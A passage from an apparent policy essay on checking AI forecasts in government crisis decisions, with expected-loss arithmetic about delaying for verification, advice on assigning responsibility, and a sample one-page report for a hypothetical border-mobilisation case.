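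The objection is right about a government that reports only that the advice passed its checks. Reporting the measured rate of errors the checks miss answers most of it. A government that has no record of this rate should describe the checks and say that it does not know how many errors they miss.

**A crisis may leave no time for checks.** Hughes and colleagues accept that checking AI output by hand can use up the time the AI saved, and the American standards require analysis to arrive early enough to act on. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how soon an attack might come. Suppose mobilising causes a loss of 1 unit, and being ready would prevent a loss of 20 units if an attack came. The chance of attack is 15% whether or not the country mobilises. A one-day check has a 30% chance of lowering the estimate to 2%, in which case the leader would stand down. On average, the check prevents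 a loss of 0.3 × (1 − 20 × 0.02), or 0.18 units.

If an attack is equally likely on each of the next thirty days, there is a 0.5% chance of one during the one-day delay. The expected loss from waiting is 20 × 0.005, or 0.1 units, so the check is worth the delay. If any attack would come within three days, the chance is 5% and the expected loss is 1 unit, so the leader should mobilise first and continue checking afterwards.

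**Dividing the work among many contributors may make it harder to hold anyone responsible.** If a panel, a judge, three analysts and a red team all contribute, each can blame the others if the advice is wrong, and the leader can claim to have followed the process. Hughes and colleagues hold that the analysts who produce an assessment remain responsible for it, including its use of AI. One named official should therefore sign the combined forecast, and the leader should sign the value trade-off. PHIA's (2025) standards also require assessments to be auditable, with full references, so an inquiry could see who knew what before the decision.

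Personal responsibility can also encourage the hedging that Senator Wallop complained about. Under the American standards, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, but this instruction may not be enough. It would help to judge officials on their whole record of forecasts instead of one bad outcome.

### The one-page report for the border case

Suppose the leader accepts the border-case debate's losses of 1 unit for mobilising, 50 for an attack on an unprepared country and 30 for an attack on a prepared one. The one-page report might then read as follows.

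| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Main message | There is about a 22% chance ("unlikely") that the neighbour attacks within thirty days if we do not mobilise. On the losses you gave us, mobilising is better unless it would add more than about 11 percentage points to that chance. The AI adviser recommended against mobilising. |
| Claims checked | Image analysts confirmed the troop numbers and the field hospitals. Military archives show field hospitals at two of the last three exercises as well. |
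| AI forecasts | Three models gave 12%, 15% and 18%. They have often been wrong together, so they count as about 1.4 independent votes. |
| Human forecasts | Three analysts who had not seen those figures gave 18%, 24% and 30%. |
| Dissent | The analyst at 30% thinks the neighbour may want to seize one district without winning a wider war. All three models rely on an intercepted message that the troops go home on Friday. Without it, they give 28% to 40%. |
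| What we could not test | Whether the message is genuine, whether the neighbour's government has decided to attack, and whether mobilising would provoke or deter it. |
| What would change the forecast | Blood supplies at the border by Thursday would raise it to about 63%. If none appear, it falls to about 11%. |
| Responsibility | The head of assessments signs the forecast. You decide how to value the losses and whether to mobilise. |

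The catch rates, prompts and complete answers go in an annex. The report contradicts the AI adviser's recommendation mainly because of the leader's view of the losses. Even with the adviser's own figure of 15%, the calculation made for the debate supports mobilising, unless mobilising would raise that figure by about seven points.
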